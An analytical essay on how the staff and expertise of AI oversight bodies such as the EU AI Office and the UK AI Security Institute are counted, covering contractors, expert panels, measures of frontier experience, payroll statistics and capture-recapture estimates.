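Contractors on the risk lots do much of what a testing body's own staff would otherwise do. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could contribute to harm and when the risk becomes serious. They build new evaluations that only the Commission may use, and fit existing public ones into the same framework. On request, they run complex tests, such as red-teaming and uplift studies (tests of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous). The office's own Technology Specialists may do this work too, so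 a staff count could include some of the people who do it and leave out others.

*Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the cyber lot at €2 million and the CBRN and loss of control lots at €1.8 million each, which leaves €3.48 million for the other three. The CBRN lot went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The work will take three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group is leading the work on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028, with four other organisations and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

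The budget limits how much of these organisations' time the office gets. If the CBRN lot is worth €1.8 million over three years, the six organisations share €600,000 a year. That is an average of €100,000 each, which probably pays for less than one full-time specialist per organisation.

The whole tender is worth €9.08 million over three years, or about €3 million a year. If a full-time specialist costs a contractor €150,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for about 20 full-time equivalents. At €250,000, it would pay for about 12. Both estimates are too high because some of the money goes on software and computing. But even ten people would add about a quarter to a safety unit of about 40, and a staff count would not include them.

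### The Joint Research Centre and ENISA

The AI Office gets some of its help from other parts of the EU's administration, including the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Centre's researchers are Commission staff and belong in the Commission's total, but they work for a different department from the AI Office. Researchers from the two bodies wrote a paper together, published by the Commission, on how to weigh what a model evaluation reveals against the time, data, computing power and access it requires. A count of the AI Office's staff would presumably include the researchers who work there but not their co-authors from the Centre.

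ENISA is more distant from the AI Office, since it is a separate agency with its own staff, whom the Commission covers in a different budget document. The Next Web reports that ENISA received GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, within about a week of its release in September 2026. That may save the AI Office a lot of cyber testing, but Virkkunen described ENISA's support as going to the Commission's digital department and its cybersecurity unit. As with any older agency, it would be fair to add only the hours ENISA's staff spend on AI to the AI Office's capacity.

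### Sixty experts and very little time

The Scientific Panel is easily the largest group of named outsiders around the AI Office, but it probably contributes the fewest hours. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at that number and sets renewable two-year terms. Members keep their ordinary jobs, mostly in universities.

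The rules don't set a number of working days, but members have to attend meetings, comment on documents and put in "the necessary effort". For each task that the AI Office requests, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Only these three receive a fee, while other members can claim travel expenses. If the office requested ten tasks in a year and each took three people 15 days apiece, the panel of 60 would spend 450 days on them, or about two full-time equivalents at 220 working days a year.

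Meetings add little to this. The European Commission records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. If all 60 members had come for a full day, the office would have gained just over a quarter of one person's working year. That time might be very useful, since the members include some of the best-known researchers in the field, but their advice doesn't replace staff who run the tests.

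The panel also takes up staff time. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre jointly run its secretariat, which checks for conflicts of interest and handles requests for help. Some of those requests come from national authorities, so the office shares the panel's 60 members with them. Some members would not count as technical under a narrow definition. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience and for expertise in at least one of eight areas. These range from measuring the computing power used in training to risks to fundamental rights, and the members include law professors.

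Adding the panel to other lists of experts also risks counting the same people twice. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is on the panel and is also, according to Verdict, the Lead Scientific Adviser. Adam Gleave, another member, co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the CBRN contract. Bengio is on the panel too, so both the EU and Britain could count him as an outside expert. Organisations can also be counted twice. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI for biological threat evaluations when the AI Office chose it (SecureBio, 2026).

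A separate Advisory Forum gives the Commission expert advice on the AI Act. The Brussels Times reports that its members come from industry, academia and civil society. They are there partly to bring in the views of people affected by the rules, so it makes little sense to count them as enforcement capacity.

### A worked example: 28, 38 or 51

Suppose an oversight body has 30 people on its payroll. Four of them work half time, and two others, both full-time, are on loan to another ministry. Five people are on loan to the body from other employers, and six contractors work there full time. It also has a panel of ten experts, who each work 20 days of a 220-day working year for it.

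| Group | Names | Payroll FTE | Working FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees at work in the body | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Half-time employees | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Employees on loan to another ministry | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Secondees from other employers | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Full-time contractors | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Panel members (10 × 20 ÷ 220) | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **51** | **28** | **37.9** |

The body can report 28 full-time equivalents on its payroll, about 38 working for it, or 51 people it draws on. The largest figure is 82 per cent higher than the smallest and includes two people who are not currently working for the body.

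The panel accounts for a fifth of the names (10 of 51) but only 2.4 per cent of the working time, so a wrong estimate of its hours has little effect on the working total. If the members gave 10 days each instead of 20, that total would fall by less than half a full-time job. The contractors affect it much more. If all six contracts ended, it would drop from 37.9 to 31.9, while the payroll figure would stay at 28.

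The proportion of technical staff can shift even further. Suppose the only technical people are 12 of the full-time employees at work in the body and all of the secondees, contractors and panel members. Technical staff are then 43 per cent of the payroll (12 ÷ 28) but 63 per cent of those doing the work (23.9 ÷ 37.9), even though the definition of "technical" is the same in both counts.

### Should outsiders count?

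Leaving full-time contractors and incoming secondees out of an AI safety institute's staff count is hard to defend, because they do the work the institute exists to do. If contractors were excluded, two institutes with the same number of people testing models would have very different counts if one had permission to hire and the other only had money for contracts. Employing some experts permanently would also make no sense. A specialist in radiological weapons may be essential for three weeks a year and have little to do otherwise.

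Outside arrangements also let a body use the expertise of people it cannot hire. The AI Office's contract agents must be citizens of an EU country. Thirteen of the 60 panel members, including Bengio, are listed under countries outside the EU. The office could not have recruited them through the July call unless they were also EU citizens.

Neither a payroll count nor a count of outsiders shows how long people stay, which is what matters for continuity. The usual objection to relying on contractors is that when a three-year contract ends, the people who know why a test has a particular threshold may move on to other clients. The Commission has reduced this risk by asking for evaluation tools of its own, which it will presumably still have in 2029, but somebody has to know how to use them. The objection is weakened by the fact that employees can leave early too. A contract agent, who is on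 the payroll, has stayed only a third as long as FAR.AI's contract lasts if she leaves after her first year.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. An evaluation company may want work from the same developers whose models it tests for a government. Members of the Commission's Scientific Panel may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, during their term. Past jobs don't disqualify candidates, but candidates must declare any from the last five years. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, is a member. The Commission's own contract agents are also subject to conflict-of-interest rules, so the risk isn't confined to outsiders. Because of such conflicts, a body may have to keep some outside experts off some cases, and a total that includes them will overstate how many people it can use on any one company.

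Security rules also limit what outside experts can do. The AI Office can refuse the panel's request for information from a developer if it sees a risk to confidentiality. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and contributors for that task get access. CAISI works closely with the US intelligence agencies, and a guest researcher without a clearance cannot take part in classified work. The researcher can still do valuable work on unclassified evaluations, but cannot fully replace a cleared colleague who leaves.

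The strongest reason for a regulator to count outsiders separately is that they lack its legal powers. A contractor can find that a model is dangerous, but only the Commission can send the developer a binding request or fine it. Even the panel needs the support of a third of its members, 20 out of 60, to ask the Commission to request information. If the AI Office doubled its contractors and hired no one, it would have more test results but the same number of people to read them, write to the company and defend the decision in court.

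## Measuring seniority and frontier experience

Two bodies with the same number of technical staff can differ greatly in what those people know. Twenty recent graduates can't replace twenty people with years of "frontier experience", which roughly means experience building or testing the most capable AI models. Governments and their critics have tried to measure it by adding up staff members' years of experience, listing their former employers, and pointing to the people in charge or the lack of them. Pay and publications are less direct evidence.

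### Adding up years

The British government has measured the seniority of its AI researchers by adding up their years of experience. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair its new AI taskforce, the technology department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. On 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that it had raised the total to over 50 years in 11 weeks. In its second progress report, on 30 October, the taskforce claimed 150 (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It then became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, called cumulative years its "core KPI" (key performance indicator) and put the total at 168.

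| Date | Total years | What the body said it was counting | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | Experience in frontier AI | 1 |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | Collective experience at the frontier of AI | Not given |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Frontier AI research experience | Not given |
| 5 February 2024 | 168 | Cumulative years of frontier AI experience | 23 |
| 9 February 2024 | Over 165 | Combined experience, without the word "frontier" | Two dozen |
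| 20 May 2024 | Not given | – | Over 30 |

None of these reports defines frontier experience. Members of the taskforce's September team had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, but also at two non-profits, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and a university centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only researcher in June 2023, had paused a PhD to join the government, so his three years of experience probably included doctoral work. Four days after Hogarth's report, the AI Safety Institute (2024) used the even looser phrase "combined experience", which could include a decade of ordinary software engineering.

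The count may have been generous. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged 7.3 years each. In the same report, Hogarth introduced Geoffrey Irving as one of the world's leading AI safety researchers and credited him with eight years in machine learning. Either the average member of the team had been in the field nearly as long as Irving, or the institute was counting more than time spent on the most advanced models.

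The "core KPI" disappeared soon afterwards. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, gives the number of researchers but not their total years of experience, perhaps simply because a headcount is easier to explain.

In autumn 2024, *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* used the early figure to criticise the EU AI Office. In it, Petropoulos and Reddel of the think tank Centre for Future Generations wrote that the British institute had hired "over 50 years' worth of frontier-lab technical expertise" within three months. The taskforce's claim was broader, since it also counted experience at organisations such as Redwood Research, which is not a frontier lab. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 50 years were spent at frontier labs, because the taskforce never broke the figure down by employer. Petropoulos and Reddel also gave no total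 for the AI Office. They compared the British figure with two vacancies there, which were a real problem but not a measure of its staff's experience.

### What a total hides

Suppose two ten-person teams each have a total of 30 years of frontier experience. In the even team, everyone has three years. In the top-heavy team, three people have eight years each and the other seven have about ten months each.

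| | Even team | Top-heavy team |
|---|---|---|
| Total years | 30 | 30 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 3 | 0.9 |
| People with at least five years | 0 | 3 |
| Share of the total lost if the most experienced person leaves | 10% | 27% |
| Total a year later, if nobody joins or leaves | 40 | 40 |

The total and the mean are the same for these teams. The medians differ, but the median for the team with three veterans would still be 0.9 if those veterans had two years each instead of eight. Publishing the number of people with at least one, three and five years of experience would be more useful and take no more work than adding up the total.

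Which team is better depends on the job. The even team could probably run more routine evaluations without supervision, while the top-heavy team has someone senior enough to respond when a developer's chief scientist disputes a result.

Another weakness is that the total grows without any hiring, because staff gain experience every year. In the last row of the table, it rises by a third in a year this way. If the British institute counted time in its own service, 23 researchers would have added almost six years to its total in three months just by staying. That would be about a third of the rise from 150 to 168 years.

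### Former employers

Named employers are easier to check than years of experience. The AI Security Institute says that Irving and Chris Summerfield "have collectively led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford", but their careers are quite different, and "collectively" leaves unclear who led teams where. According to Hogarth, Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, while Summerfield is an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience who began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up.

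A person's former employer is also weak evidence of what they did there. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's work on governance, including regulation and safety protocols. That experience is valuable to a government, but a tally of OpenAI alumni would not distinguish it from Irving's. tportal infers that Simon Möller, whom the AI Office hired from Google, knows how large companies develop and test their systems. He may well know this, but many Google employees have never worked on a frontier model.

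Lists of alumni also go out of date quickly, and one compiled from hiring announcements would still include people who have since left. tportal reports that Wout Schellaert, who did safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. The taskforce's October 2023 report listed Rumman Chowdhury, formerly of Twitter, as a new recruit, but by February Hogarth was thanking her and promising to find other ways to collaborate.

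### Pay and grade

Employers usually pay more for people they consider senior, so pay should give some indication of expertise. The AI Security Institute's July 2026 job advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, lists five levels, from £65,000–£75,000 at level 3 to £145,000 at level 7. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance". Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, £74,605, and differ only in the allowance, which reaches £70,395 at level 7. Comparing base salaries alone would therefore miss the difference between the institute's two highest levels.

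A British level 5 cannot sensibly be converted into an EU grade. Graduate-level contract agents at the European Commission belong to function group IV, which has grades 13 to 18. Their starting grade depends on qualifications and professional experience, and two years at a frontier developer probably count for no more than two years at an ordinary software company. The British institute bases pay on the scope of the role and relevant experience, and the security advert puts engineering ability and "trajectory" ahead of a long CV.

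Salaries can be compared by converting them to one currency. In 2025 Transformer found AI Office adverts offering between $55,000 and $120,000. At the exchange rate in the same article, the British range is about $88,000 to $196,000, so the top British salary is 63 per cent higher. However, the British advert is about a year newer, and the gap in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff pay very little tax. Both bodies pay far less than the leading AI companies, where Transformer puts technical pay packages at seven figures or more.

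The pay gap is better evidence of whom each body can attract than of whom it employs. The taskforce admitted in 2023 that it could not compete on pay and instead recruited people who cared about the mission. An engineer who accepts £75,000 for that reason can still be excellent. Grades can also lag behind ability. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, blames the civil service's rigid promotion structures for frustration among staff. Pay levels are probably most useful for tracking one body over time, after adjusting for pay rises.

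### Publications

The taskforce also cited papers, claiming in October 2023 that "our research team and partners" had published hundreds at top conferences. It had 11 partner organisations by then, so the number is almost useless as a measure of the team. One of its three examples, on letting the public help write the principles that guide an AI model, came from the Collective Intelligence Project. That organisation was a partner, but its founders were also due to join the taskforce on secondment, so the paper could be credited to either the team or a partner.

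Publication records are good evidence about academics but weak evidence about nearly everyone else. Companies keep much of their work on frontier models secret, and an engineer who secures the computers on which evaluations run may never publish anything. Wallich warns that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can also make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. One likely reason is that panels can't look up a candidate's papers without knowing the candidate's name.

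### The AI Office's two empty posts

The easiest measure to verify is whether the senior scientific posts are filled. When the AI Office opened, its safety unit had no head. The office also had no chief scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024), and that post stayed empty for longer.

MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reports that the Commission looked for a lead scientific adviser on AI among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel thought this hopeless because they doubted that the EU institutions employed any highly qualified AI scientists. The Commission also advertised the job in November and December 2024, with a preference for a European. Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* reports that by May 2025 it had received dozens of applications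 but still had no adviser. The adviser was supposed to lead the AI Office's scientific approach to general-purpose models, especially testing, so the office had to prepare for enforcement without the person who would decide what counted as good testing.

The Commission eventually hired an insider, Delescluse, to run the safety unit and an outsider, Abate, to advise the office. Delescluse had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and EU technology funding. Abate was appointed as enforcement began, more than two years after the office opened, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous ones. This work is closer to the question of whether an AI agent will stay within its limits than to the practice of training a language model.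 He has also won a chair in control engineering, according to the University of Cambridge's *Alessandro Abate appointed to the Professorship of Control Engineering*. Oxford does not specify how much time he will give the AI Office.

Neither Delescluse nor Abate came to the office from an AI developer. Checking only whether their posts are filled would give the office full marks from August 2026, while counting the frontier-lab alumni in those posts would give it zero. Both scores would be unfair. A head of unit needs to get decisions through the Commission, which Delescluse presumably knows how to do, and Abate is a serious scientist.

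It is less certain how much damage the vacancies did. Petropoulos and Reddel argued that without a well-qualified adviser the office would struggle to attract technical staff. Hogarth clearly believed something similar, since he used Irving's arrival to invite other researchers to apply. But according to Transformer, the Commission still recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The missing leaders may have affected who applied, or how long recruits stayed, more than how many people the office could hire.

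Oversight bodies outside Brussels also have gaps in their leadership. The British institute has an interim director, Adam Beaumont, and the American centre had no leader in November 2026, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026).

### How long experience stays useful

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, models improve eightfold in those areas in the two years after someone leaves a developer. Some of what she knows will then no longer apply, and she may not know the company's current training methods or which safeguards it has replaced. She will still know how to design an experiment, and probably how a company behaves when a safety test could delay a launch.

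One way to allow for this is to give older years less weight. Suppose that everyone in the two ten-person teams has worked on frontier models up to the present, that the latest two years count in full, and that each earlier pair of years counts half as much as the pair after it. Three years are then worth 2.5 and eight years 3.75. The even team scores 25 (10 × 2.5) and the top-heavy team 17.25 (3 × 3.75 + 6), although their raw totals are equal. The rate is invented, but any discount of this kind favours the even team because its members have fewer old years.

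The case against discounting older experience is that experience may build on itself. Someone who has watched five generations of models fail in different ways might be better at predicting how the sixth will fail, and a formula that gives less weight to the first four would miss that. An oversight body could avoid deciding whether to discount by publishing the year each person last worked on a frontier model, grouped so that no one can be identified.

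### Testing and security experience

Counting only time at developers is hard to justify when the job is testing models. By 2023, the non-profit ARC Evals, now METR, had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, though it built no such models itself. For the British institute's early work, the security firm Trail of Bits divided cyberattacks into tasks on which experts could judge a language model, and another company, Faculty, looked for ways around models' safeguards. A year of such work probably prepares an evaluator better than a year spent making a chatbot faster.

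Security experience is different from frontier experience. Beaumont, for example, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A specialist who has defended networks for 15 years but never tested a model has no frontier experience, and adding her 15 years to the total would obscure a colleague's three years of evaluating models. A count should therefore list years at developers, years of outside testing and years in security separately. Some people will have more than one kind of experience. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Trail of Bits work, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI.

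### Loyalty and the way back to industry

The argument for hiring from developers is that rules work better when the people writing them know how companies train and release models. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Transformer that regulators need such people to set computing thresholds or decide what a company must make auditable. The argument is plausible, although Law used to work at DeepMind. Nobody seems to have compared the work of evaluators who have been at a developer with that of evaluators who haven't.

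The opposite worry is that former insiders will go easy on their old employers, or on future ones. The taskforce justified public testing by saying that AI companies should not mark their own homework. That argument is harder to defend if a tester helped build the system a year earlier.

The EU has had two public disputes of this type, neither about the AI Office. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as a chief economist with a say in penalties for large technology companies. She withdrew after politicians, including the French president, objected to a non-EU candidate. In 2026 the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, a member of Siemens' supervisory board, its unpaid envoy for industrial AI. It explained in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that his expertise was "not immediately available to the same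 extent in the Commission". He agreed to suspend his seat on a Google Cloud advisory board during the mandate, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Kommission ernennt erstmals KI-Sonderbeauftragten*. Four civil society organisations still complained of a conflict of interest, which led to the European Ombudsman's case *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). These disputes are evidence that such appointments provoke political opposition, but not that either person would have favoured a company.

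There is less evidence of movement back to industry than the worry suggests. David Krueger, who helped to set up the British taskforce, returned to academia. Wallich went to a non-profit, and at least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer. None of those moves was to an AI developer, but they are only the publicly known ones, and junior staff can leave without anyone outside noticing. The taskforce's appointees were subject to the British government's business appointment rules, which cover the jobs people take after leaving. Figures on how many technical staff had gone to work for a developer within two years would be better evidence than a few individual cases.

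## How the figures are gathered, from payrolls to public profiles

The AI Security Institute (AISI) almost certainly knows how many people work for it. According to its job advert *People Data Lead*, one member of staff looks after its data on headcount, joiners, leavers, progression and pay. Outsiders see only a number from a department's payroll return, a minister's answer, an annual report or a recruitment page, and that number may no longer mean what it did in AISI's own records.

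| Source | What it records | How often | Level | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll statistics | People and working time, by grade | Monthly in Britain and the US | Department or agency | A unit disappears inside the total |
| Budget annexes | Authorised posts, or estimates of future working time | Yearly, or with a proposed law | Institution, programme or law | Readers take a plan for people |
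| Parliamentary answers | Whatever the member asked about, as the ministry understood it | Irregularly | Any | The answer covers a different group |
| Freedom-of-information replies | Information that the body already holds | On request | Any | The body refuses, or refers the requester elsewhere |
| Annual reports | Average and year-end staff, plus selected achievements | Yearly | Department, with remarks on units | A remark gains authority from the audited tables near it |
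| Recruitment pages | What the body wants candidates to know | Irregularly, often without a date | The body itself | An old or generous figure stays online |

Budget annexes differ from the rest because they look forward, as the European Commission's estimate of 53 full-time equivalents for the AI Office did.

### A directorate inside a total of 3,860

Until the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department published staff numbers and payroll costs every month, according to the page for its February figures (DSIT, 2026). Its April return lists 3,684 people on the payroll and 176 contingent workers, a total of 3,860 for the department itself (DSIT, 2026). The return has separate rows for six other bodies, including the Met Office and the UK Space Agency, but not for the institute.

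AISI most likely has no row of its own in the April return because the return follows an old list of agencies, and the institute was never an agency. Building Digital UK, which extends broadband networks, does have a row. It used to be an executive agency, and the return still calls it one, although it became a directorate of the department, like AISI, in November 2025. Size doesn't explain the institute's absence, since Building Digital UK's row shows 258 people and *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, another job advert, gives AISI "around 250 staff".

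The department's total can't substitute for the institute's missing row. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) put its payroll headcount at 2,319 in March 2025 and 3,895 a year later. That is an increase of 1,576, about six times the size of the institute. Part of the increase came from absorbing Building Digital UK's 247 people and a cyber directorate from the Cabinet Office. The institute could have doubled or halved in size that year without the change being detectable from the department's totals.

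Broader statistics have the same problem. The Office for National Statistics' *Public sector employment, UK* (2026) draws on a quarterly survey with a 100 per cent response rate in the civil service, but its results are not broken down below department level. An annual civil service survey also records each employee's profession, function and office location, according to the Cabinet Office's *Quality and Methodology Information for Civil Service Statistics 2026* (2026). This survey could show how many digital specialists a department had, but not how many of them tested AI models.

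The most detailed official source is the organisation chart that DSIT released every quarter. It names only senior civil servants, but DSIT's *2026-04-30 Organogram (Junior)* breaks the remaining posts down by unit, grade, profession and region. These charts can go down to a single AI team, such as the "DSIT - AI Policy" unit in DSIT's *2024-12-31 Organogram (Junior)*. They are still a poor guide to technical staff, because they use job titles like "DSIT Manager" and the department replaces small numbers with "<5". If a unit has one row with 30 full-time equivalents and ten rows marked "<5", and each of those ten stands for at least one full-time job, the unit's total is between 40 and just under 80.

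Payroll returns also contain plain mistakes. For July 2024, DSIT (2024) gave the Met Office a headcount of 2,305.699033 and 2,428 full-time equivalents. A headcount can't have decimals, and it shouldn't be lower than the full-time equivalent, so somebody almost certainly swapped the columns. In the same file, Building Digital UK's row repeats the June figures because the July ones were late. The total for September 2023 rose by 1,075 because DSIT (2023) had added the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to the return, but somebody who plotted the totals over time without reading the notes would mistake the rise for new hiring.

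### What happens when a unit moves

On 22 July 2026 the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would reorganise its departments and move several units, including the AI Security Institute, to the Cabinet Office. DSIT has since closed, and two other departments and the Cabinet Office now do its work, according to its former page on the government website, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

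The statistics may take much longer to reflect the move of the institute's staff. When the government created DSIT in February 2023, some of its staff stayed on their old department's payroll, and DSIT planned to add them to its organisation charts only as they changed payroll in spring 2024. DSIT published another chart under its own name on 3 November 2026, more than three months after the announcement of the institute's move. If payrolls change as slowly this time, the Cabinet Office could run the institute for a year while its staff appear in another department's figures.

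They will also be hard to see once they arrive. *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office shrank from 6,190 to 5,390 full-time equivalents between September and December 2025. That loss of 800 is more than three times the institute's staff.

The answer to a parliamentary question of October 2025 suggests that such moves can break a series of staffing figures. The question asked for full-time equivalents at each grade in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit that followed it, and whichever teams now did the unit's work. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), a republished copy of the answer, gives only one figure, about 32.9 full-time equivalents in the unit in spring 2024, with no breakdown by grade. DSIT declined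 to answer for the earlier period because the centre had then belonged to another department. It had no later figure because it had disbanded the unit and spread its work across other teams, though the same people may all still have worked there.

### Ministers' answers

Parliamentary questions can produce figures for units smaller than a department because the person asking chooses the unit, though the ministry decides how to answer. In 2023 a member of parliament asked how many AI researchers worked in DSIT. According to Parallel Parliament, the department replied that it had 14 in one team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was the institute's predecessor. Anyone who quotes 14 as the department's total is assuming that nobody else there did AI research.

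In February 2024 another member asked how many civil servants worked on the government's register of AI risks. Saqib Bhatti, answering for the department, said ten did, and that they belonged to the "AI Policy Directorate and AI Safety Institute of roughly 200 officials", according to Parallel Parliament. In the same month Hogarth counted 23 researchers at the institute. Both numbers may be accurate, but the 200 includes teams for regulation, strategy and international work, so it isn't the size of the institute. Bhatti also mentioned risk teams in at least 15 other departments, but DSIT held no staff numbers for them, so a national total can't be calculated from his answer.

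The website's copy of the answer gives Bhatti's job as Shadow Minister (Education), an opposition post he took up later. The site seems to attach each politician's latest job to everything he or she has ever said in parliament. This is unlikely to mislead anyone about Bhatti, but a site that handled staff numbers the same way would show this year's headcount next to an answer from 2024.

### Withheld numbers and unaudited ones

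Freedom-of-information requests may not fill these gaps. In June 2024 somebody asked DSIT how many permanent staff, temporary staff and contractors it had employed in 2023. DSIT's *Response* (2024) withheld all three numbers, on the grounds that the monthly workforce data were already public and the annual accounts would follow. That is reasonable for a departmental total, though unhelpful. A request about the institute should have a better chance, because the department publishes no separate row for it. It might still fail if it asked about groups small enough to identify individuals, or about staff from the intelligence services. In the EU and the United States the equivalent laws give access to existing records, so an agency that has never made a list of its technical staff generally doesn't have to create one.

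In his opening statement to the annual report, Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary (its most senior official), listed among the year's achievements that the institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff". The table of staff numbers, which DSIT marks as audited, gives an average of 3,831 full-time equivalents for the core department over the year but no separate figure for the institute. Citing "the department's audited annual report" for the 100 would therefore wrongly suggest that the number had been audited.

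An audited average for the year understates how many staff a growing body has at the end of it. If a unit grows steadily from 60 people to 120 over a year, its average is 90, a quarter below the number in post at the end.

Figures can also differ between tables in the same report. One table lists 138 senior civil servants for 31 March 2025 and another lists 176, presumably because they cover different parts of the department. For contractors, the report lists 253 well-paid "off-payroll" workers in the core department at the end of March 2026, while the monthly return for April lists 176 contingent workers. Some contracts may have ended with the financial year, or the two sources may define a contractor differently.

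The report is more useful on staff loans. At the end of March, 186 people from other organisations were working in the department, and 128 of them were on its payroll. So a payroll count there left out about a third of the borrowed staff. The table doesn't show how many of the 186 worked on AI.

Recruitment pages give figures for the institute itself, but they are hard to date. The advert with "around 250 staff" is undated and uses the name AI Safety Institute, which the government dropped in February 2025. The advert may predate that change, or it may be a later one that reuses old text, in which case the figure could be current or could also date from before the change.

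### Estimates from profiles and papers

Outsiders who don't trust the official figures or can't find any can build their own list of staff. They search a professional network such as LinkedIn for people who name the body as their employer, then add names from its organisation chart and the bylines of its papers. The researcher who gave Dagens PS the estimate of about 35 supervisors at the AI Office presumably had to rely on evidence like this.

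Each source misses different people. Many engineers never publish, and someone with a background in intelligence may have no public profile. The sources also include people who shouldn't be counted. Some people forget to update their profiles when they leave, and a paper's authors may include a university partner who never worked for the body. The AI Office is particularly difficult to cover this way because the European Commission doesn't usually name junior officials.

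A simple list therefore tends to be too short, but the overlap between two lists gives some idea of how many people are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a researcher finds 24 staff members on an institute's papers and 30 through professional profiles, and 12 people are on both lists. She has seen 42 different people (24 + 30 − 12). Of the 30 people with profiles, 12 are also on papers, which is 40 per cent. If the papers include 40 per cent of the whole staff as well, then 24 is 40 per cent of the total, and the total is 60:

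24 × 30 ÷ 12 = 60

By this estimate, 18 people work at the institute without appearing on either list.

The result is sensitive to small errors. If the researcher misses three matches, for example by not noticing that "A. J. Smith" on a paper is "Alex Smith" on a profile, the overlap falls to 9 and the estimate rises to 80. If five of the people with profiles but no papers have left, the second list shrinks to 25 and the estimate falls to 50. Even with perfect lists, the estimate is imprecise because the overlap is only 12. A standard version of the formula for small samples gives 59, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 42 to 75.

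The calculation also assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here. Researchers who publish usually want people to know where they work, so they tend to have profiles as well. The same people then turn up twice, the overlap is too large, and the estimate comes out too low. Splitting the same 42 people into two groups shows the effect:

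| Group | On papers | With profiles | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 | 22 | 11 | 20 × 22 ÷ 11 = 40 |
| Other staff | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 × 8 ÷ 1 = 32 |
| Everyone together | 24 | 30 | 12 | 24 × 30 ÷ 12 = 60 |

Estimating the groups separately gives a total of 72 people. The combined calculation gives 60, 12 fewer, because it treats visible researchers and much less visible colleagues as if they were alike. Splitting the staff this way is better when the person counting knows enough to do it, although the estimate of 32 depends on a single person who appears on both lists. Splitting also can't account for people who have no chance of being on either list. The data would be the same if the institute employed another 15 people who never publish and have no profiles, which would bring its staff to 87.

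The estimate can instead be too high if people on one list are less likely to appear on the other, for instance because engineers have profiles and academics only have papers. That seems less likely for an AI safety institute, so an estimate of 60 is probably conservative, provided that the names are current and the matches are right. It would still cover everyone publicly linked to the institute, including secondees and contractors, so anyone comparing it with a payroll figure would need to adjust it first.

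### How a plan becomes a headcount

An online database gives the AI Office's headcount as 100 and marks the number as confirmed, but it relies on a February 2024 report about planned staffing. The number comes from the minutes of a meeting between the European Commission and diplomats from the member states. Kroet described the minutes in early February 2024 in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. According to the minutes, the office would need about 100 staff, of whom 20 would transfer from within the Commission and 80 would come from elsewhere.

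The AI Office did not exist at that point. Its legal basis was due to take effect on 21 February, and the Commission didn't open the office until June. The 100 in the database was a planned figure, as Kroet made clear, and not an old headcount. Somebody mistakenly entered it in a headcount field, which couldn't show that these staff "will be needed". "Confirmed" may only have meant that a reputable outlet had printed the number, but most readers will assume that somebody had checked how many people worked there.

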